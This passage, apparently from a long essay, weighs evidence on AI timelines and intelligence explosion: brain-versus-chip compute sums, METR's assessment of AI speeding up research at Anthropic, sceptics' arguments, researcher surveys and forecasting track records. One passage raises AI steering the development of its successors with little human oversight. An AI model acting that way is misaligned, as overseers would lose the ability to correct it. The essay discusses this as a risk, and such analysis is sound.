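OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem may be an early example. The company said that its models took 88 hours, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. If the 10,000 agents it reportedly used all ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's, but nobody could have hired 10,000 mathematicians for four days.

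Adding more copies of an AI model has diminishing returns. The copies tend to have the same blind spots, so many of them will try the same idea or miss the same mistake. Copies doing AI research also take up chips that their experiments need, because testing an idea usually requires training a model.

Most copies of a human-level AI would not necessarily do research. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts the number of AI systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his 95% interval spans several orders of magnitude. He expects demand for such systems to limit their number more than computing power does. In his median case, most of them are companions, secretaries and game characters, which would do little to speed up AI research.

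### Altman's claim about data centres

On 19 February 2026, at a summit in India, Sam Altman said that by the end of 2028 data centres could contain more intellectual capacity than human minds do. Forbes India paraphrases the speech and gives no calculation to support the claim, but we can test one version of it using FLOP/s.

At Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain, eight billion people perform

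8 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

The AI chips sold through 2025, equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, can do about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Three more years at Epoch AI's latest growth rate, 2.6-fold a year, would bring the total at the end of 2028 to

2.02 × 10^22 × 2.6^3 ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP/s.

That is about 4% of humanity's total. The answer is very different with a brain estimate 100 times lower or higher.

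| FLOP/s per brain | FLOP/s for eight billion people | AI chips at the end of 2028 | When AI chips would catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | 4.4 times humanity | Mid-2027 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 4.4% of humanity | 2032 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 0.044% of humanity | 2037 |

Altman's date holds if a brain does no more than about 4.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a low but possible value between Moravec's 1988 and 1998 estimates. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the world's AI computing would have to grow more than sevenfold every year to catch up by the end of 2028. Counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones only doubles the machines' share.

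The total overstates the machines' computing power because it uses peak speeds and assumes that every chip sold is still running in 2028. But the comparison also overstates how much intellectual work eight billion human brains can do, because people use much of their brains to see and move, and they sleep for a third of the day.

The sum also assumes that a FLOP/s in a data centre is worth as much as one in a head. We can avoid the brain altogether by counting copies of a real model. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each piece of text, so it needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s to run at human reading speed. At 10% of peak speed, the chips sold through 2025 could do the arithmetic for

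2 × 10^21 / (2 × 10^11) = 10^10 copies,

or ten billion, although memory would probably run out first. By this measure data centres had overtaken humanity before Altman spoke. Nobody believes that they had overtaken its intellectual capacity, because a copy of Kimi K2 can't do most of what a person can. The number of copies only starts to matter once each one can do the job.

In the same speech, Altman made the more testable claim that a superintelligent system would run a major corporation better than its executives and do better research than leading scientists. People can check this without measuring a brain.

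### Reasons to expect delays

Nicholas Bloom, an economist at Stanford, and three co-authors found that research is getting harder in many fields. In semiconductors, doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Sceptics cite this as evidence that AI research will also slow down, however many AI researchers there are.

The 18-fold increase is less discouraging than it sounds, because it was spread over about 21 doublings of chip density, one roughly every two years. That is about 15% per doubling, since 1.15^21 ≈ 19. In the model above, k would be 1.15, far below 2. Chip density didn't grow explosively because a denser chip doesn't make its designers twice as productive, so companies had to hire more of them. AI, however, can do some of the research needed to improve it. If AI software got harder to improve at the same rate as chips,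 each doubling would need to speed up research by only 15% to keep pace. Nobody knows whether software is that easy to improve, and it may be much harder.

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times that intelligence is most valuable where feedback is quick and clear. AI has transformed programming, mathematics and weather forecasting, where its answers can be checked quickly. Cancer research needs experiments on living systems that take years, and a cleverer researcher may choose better experiments but must still wait five years to learn whether a patient survives that long. He also expects returns to fall because people apply AI first to the problems that suit it best.

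His main historical example is the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's nearly $2 billion cost, while 80% went on plants that made uranium and plutonium. This supports his view that brilliant people need factories, but cost is a poor measure of what slowed the project. Scientists and engineers also had to work out how to build those plants, so an AI able to do their jobs would contribute to more than the work at Los Alamos.

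Mukunda's test also implies that AI research is one of the fields where AI should help most, because developers can often find out within hours or days whether a change to a model improved its scores. His argument is therefore much stronger against a rapid cure for cancer than against rapid progress in AI. It is still relevant to superintelligence, which by Bostrom's definition must greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, including those where feedback takes years.

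The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Adoption depends on how fast people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and people to remain in control.

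That is a good reason to doubt that hospitals or courts will change quickly. An AI company faces fewer of these obstacles when it adopts its own models. Its staff write software, need no outside approval and can start using a new model months before customers do. So adoption could be slow almost everywhere else but very fast inside AI companies, the one place where its speed matters for Good's argument.

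### Eight times as much code

Evidence from inside AI companies is more directly relevant to that argument. Anthropic has published the most such evidence, though much of it measures activity rather than progress.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. The company's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculated that under several standard economic models the increase implies that each researcher's output more than doubled, though others at METR disagree with him.

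A simple version shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose that coding contributes a third of a researcher's output, and that everything else stays the same. In a common economic formula, eight times as much code then raises output by

8^(1/3) = 2 times.

Kwa assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, which is hard to check from outside. If AI's code is twice as wordy, the real increase in output is only four times, and the gain falls to 1.6 times.

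Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that, taken literally, this would mean the company gained as much from AI as it would from having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood thought that very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

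By October the self-reported figure was about 12 times, twice what Anthropic staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

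Even if the polls were accurate, the company wouldn't be progressing 12 times as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that if a share p of a process becomes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/12).

For the whole process to go twice as fast, p, the share that AI speeds up, has to be about 55%. The other 45% might be waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next. Even if AI made its share instantaneous, the whole process would go only 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic could gain little more speed until AI also sped up the rest.

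The limit can change, though. One researcher told METR that people used to skip an experiment if it took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Faster coding has therefore changed which experiments people do as well as how quickly they do them.

Anthropic's automation index is meant to measure how much of the company's AI research and development AI is taking over. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and leading work under supervision is easier than choosing which work is worth doing. The index also doesn't measure whether research has sped up.

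### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration of AI R&D by examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best public evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

The public part relies mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. It dated each model from when most employees could use it, since a model can start to help with research well before its release. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

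According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it leaves out most possible sources of error. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

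This last figure suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up. METR acknowledges that the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. The steady rise of Epoch AI's own index, which tracks the best models from all companies, fits that explanation, but Epoch AI can't include unreleased models. According to Zvi, the released models alone are compatible with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change of pace. Only the unreleased ones make a lasting change look more likely.

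Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They based this on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic didn't let them publish. They were less sure about broader work, where success is harder to define.

METR also had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and one of them said hiring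 was probably the biggest factor.

Some critics thought computing power explained more than METR allowed. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind and David Holtz of OpenAI were sceptical. They pointed to the lack of rigour that the redactions caused, or to Anthropic's spending on computing, which was growing even faster than its models' abilities. The second objection doesn't contradict METR, because if computing power was growing just as fast before, it can explain why scores rise without explaining why they started to rise faster. But besides training, Anthropic needs chips for experiments and to run the agents that help its researchers, so some of the contribution that METR attributes to AI probably depends on having far more hardware to run it on.

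Outsiders can't settle these points from the published text. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

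Anthropic seems to have understated its progress, even though a company preparing to sell shares to the public has an obvious reason to exaggerate it. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic's later estimates rose as it tested new models. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

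Taken together, this is good evidence that AI now noticeably speeds up research at one leading company. A doubling is plausible but less secure, and there is no comparable study of the other companies. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with a rapid acceleration across the industry. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of their November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

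### From a doubled pace to an explosion

Cotra believes Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold defined in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than growth in computing or other inputs. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

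Crossing the threshold wouldn't show that an explosion had begun. In the simple model, a doubled pace means that research has recently sped up by more than it got harder. Good's missing premise requires this, but the doubling shows it only for the period observed, and some of the extra speed came from people and chips that Anthropic added. A single doubling can't show whether the next one will take more or less time. Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds.

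METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing for training and experiments that would stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The researchers also heard that AI was mainly assisting people rather than working alone. McCandlish summarised their view by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that the pace could increase further by default.

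The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its timelines in November. Zvi disagrees with the group in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that when a trend is exponential, small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot, which is a reason to distrust any single year.

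Ball thinks the debate conflates two things. The first, which he calls weak recursion, is when a technology is a key input to its own production, as iron tools are in making iron. AI already helps to make AI in this way, and he sees no reason to treat that as dangerous in itself. He worries about the second, in which companies let AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight. The distinction is useful because METR's evidence mostly concerns AI as a research tool. But a tool can speed up research so much that people struggle to supervise what it produces, even if nobody decides to hand over control.

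The philosopher Dan Williams sets out a careful version of the sceptical position, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism", in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do. But he doubts that AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within a few years. One of his reasons is that changes so large and fast almost never happen, so predictions of them need unusually good evidence.

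That is a sensible starting point, but evidence can overcome it. Someone who begins with a 1% chance of rapid superintelligence, then sees evidence that is ten times more likely if it is coming than if it isn't, should raise the chance to about 9%. METR's findings are probably weaker evidence than that, since in many scenarios AI could double the pace of research without causing an intelligence explosion. Even so, a low starting estimate doesn't justify ignoring a run of such findings.

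Williams concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. He thinks they show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual than believers in superintelligence expect. They don't show that AI will develop in a different direction. Bloom's findings and Mukunda's slow experiments, for example, give no reason for progress to stop at the level of a human expert. Dettmers does argue on physical grounds that progress will stop, but the limits he describes apply to the cost of computing and have no particular connection to human ability.

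## What do researchers expect, and how well have the sceptics forecast?

People who expect superintelligence soon and people who doubt it both cite surveys of AI researchers, which contain figures that suit each side. In one survey published in September 2026, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2042, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2098.

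### What the surveys asked

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from corporate researchers. About a fifth of respondents were students. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question covered every current approach. Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so a percentage in this survey can be based on far fewer than 475 people.

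The question didn't specify a date, and someone who doubts current approaches may still expect a better one soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. But 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% and 52.4% add up to about 118%, at least 18% of respondents must hold both views. The sample is too small to show what researchers in general believe.

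AAAI also asked what share of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. About 62% of those who answered said at least half. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports them, because the program that checked it, Lean, is symbolic. But Claude, which helped find the proof, is a language model.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field since 2016, asks researchers to give dates for their forecasts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the survey round published in September 2026, which uses answers from December 2024. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

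The 2024 survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2042. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024.

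The third survey gave a later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 by a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

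None of these surveys included a question on whether brain-scale hardware would be enough. AAAI's question comes closest, because scaling up includes building bigger machines, but scaling up also includes using more data, and the question was only about existing methods. So the surveys don't measure how many researchers accept the argument from capacity.

### Why the dates differ

People often quote the panel's 2050 without its condition. Taking the condition into account, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

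80% × 50% = 40%.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5% in about 2057. The date is approximate because the two medians come from separate answers.

The panel was also predicting its own future opinion. In 2025 the institute asked what share of panelists would say, in 2030, that a "rapid progress" scenario was the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, which is how Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported it. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after criticism. The difference is large, because a panelist certain that exactly 23% would choose the rapid scenario would also be certain that most wouldn't. Similarly, AGI by the institute's definition could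 exist for years before most of the panel agreed that it did.

AI Impacts got an earlier date than the panel, 2042 rather than 2050, even though its conditions on tasks and cost were stricter. Stricter conditions normally mean a later date. AI Impacts required machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people, while the panel's definition left out physical work and allowed AI to cost five times as much. The panel's date may be later because its definition requires a product on sale, whereas AI Impacts asked only about feasibility. The need for agreement may also add some years.

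The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is even stranger. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. AI Impacts gives respondents random subsets of its questions, so the gap isn't due to asking different kinds of people. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. It shrank as the date for occupations moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023. But a difference of 56 years from a change of wording suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast.

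The way researchers combine the answers also affects the date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. If three people give probabilities of 85%, 55% and 5% for 2040, the average is 48%, so the 50% date falls after 2040. Using the median, which is 55%, puts that date before 2040.

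Survey results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at those companies. So a sample with more company staff would probably give an earlier date. Small surveys are even more sensitive to who replies. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an online copy of an older paper by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, lists a 2009 survey of 21 people at a conference on AGI. People at a more general conference in 2011 were a bit more guarded, though the two groups overlapped.

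Finally, the AI Impacts answers are two years old, so they predate AI's gold medal at the mathematics olympiad and all the proofs of 2026. The date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the survey's last two rounds, and a new round would probably move it again. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expected more from AI than it had nine months before. On a ten-level scale of a technology's impact, the average level experts expected by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

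### What forecasters got wrong

Experts have no track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, but we can still check how accurate their forecasts were on narrower questions.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, in which 169 people, roughly half experts and half superforecasters, discussed and revised their forecasts. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

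Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, events given a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so this miss proves little by itself. Hardly anyone did well on this question. In an exchange published in early 2022, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress, put it at 16% or more.

The forecasting errors have continued, though. In 2025 the institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave a probability of 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. By November 2026 Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Spread evenly over 15 years, the forecasts come to about 5% a year for the optimists and 2% for the pessimists, so a result this early should have surprised both groups,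 but the pessimists more.

The panel's forecast for METR's time horizons is easier to diagnose. In April 2026 the longest task that a model could complete with 80% reliability was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies

log2(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every seven months.

The average doubling time since 2019 was seven months. Williams notes that it has been about three to four months since 2024, so the experts were in effect using the older, slower rate. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

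Researchers haven't underestimated everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose 2,778 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download a language model and fine-tune it without help. Those forecasts look sensible given what coding agents could do in 2026.

The older forecasts cover a longer period but are harder to score. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Kurzweil repeated his date of 2029. Robin Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain within about a century if people manage to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected to wait well over 100 years for machines as intelligent and as conscious as people. His forecast is almost impossible to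 check because it includes consciousness. Gary Marcus thought it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read, comprehend and reason about new situations as fluently as people do. Nine years later, models do much of this in text, so even 2037, the earliest date in his range, looks late for that part of his forecast. He could fairly reply that they still make mistakes no fluent reader would.

Enthusiasts have a bad record too, mostly on broader claims. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Neither the brain simulation nor the $1,000 brain that Kurzweil predicted arrived on time. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person within two years. By April 2026 AI was far better than most people at many subjects, but it couldn't do everything an ordinary office worker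 does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which was much too early for the software industry as a whole.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario for how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. Williams also thinks enthusiasts have forecast AI's abilities more accurately than many of their critics. That seems right for tests with answers that a computer or an examiner can check, but the enthusiasts' forecasts about whole jobs or AI in general have usually been too early.

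Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, moved later as these results came in. In early 2025 the median date for the first general AI system was about 2031, and by July 2026 it was October 2032, so the expected wait stayed at about six years while the models improved enormously. The date for a weaker kind of general AI also slipped, to August 2028. Part of the reason may be how Metaculus defines these systems. The stronger kind has to be able to assemble a detailed model car, so the limits of robots could delay its date. The weaker kind has to pass a version of the Turing test that hardly anyone runs any more, which could delay its date too.

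By contrast, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier in its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The project forecasts when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone that doesn't depend on robots.

### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, used to dismiss forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive. In January 2022 a newspaper article claimed that AI could surpass the brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by the middle of the century. Bengio replied in an essay, *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*, that such predictions have no scientific basis, because research can stall for years or leap ahead after a breakthrough. He advised readers to be more wary of a prediction the more precise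 it seemed. He also thought it far from certain that AI could become wildly more intelligent than people, since many computing problems get exponentially harder as they grow.

Even then, he was confident that people could build machines smarter than themselves. Brains are machines too, he reasoned, and an AI would have access to more data and memory. But he changed his mind about how soon it might happen, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs. That October he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

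He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which warns that if each advance speeds up the next, "decades of progress could happen in years". In 2022 he mocked a more extreme version of that idea, that this century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the current rate.

His objection to precise dates is still mostly valid. The 2026 report stresses that experts disagree, and cites a survey on whether AI might soon compress six years of progress into two. Experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. METR (2025), which ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes it as a pilot with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. Six years of progress in two would be three times the normal pace. METR later estimated about twice the normal pace, and only for Anthropic, so neither group has been proved wrong yet.

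Bengio's change of mind is worth taking seriously because he had publicly argued the opposite and knew the technology well. But experts of equal standing disagree, including LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and still doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI.

### Do commercial interests explain the early dates?

Wladawsky-Berger points out that leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the institute's panel did. These leaders need investors to believe that it is coming soon, which is a good reason to discount what they say, particularly when they don't define what they are predicting.

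The difference Field and colleagues found between academics and company researchers may have the same cause, but there are other explanations. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to join the companies building it. Company staff also see unreleased models and internal data, like those METR relied on in its review of Anthropic.

Some people with no commercial interest in AI also expect human-level AI early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would be an unprecedented catastrophe. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. Kokotajlo used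 to work at OpenAI, but when he left in 2024 he was prepared to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company.

So money can't be the whole explanation. But Williams notes that many people who expect superintelligence soon are involved in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where people read the same forecasts and argue with each other about them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had each reached the same conclusion independently.

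Sceptics can have interests too. After leaving Meta, LeCun started a company to develop world models, and investors are more likely to fund it if they think language models are a dead end. An academic whose field has lost students and funding to language models may also hope they fail. We can't tell from these interests who is right, and a forecaster with no stake can still be inaccurate. The superforecasters who gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance had no obvious reason to want a low number.
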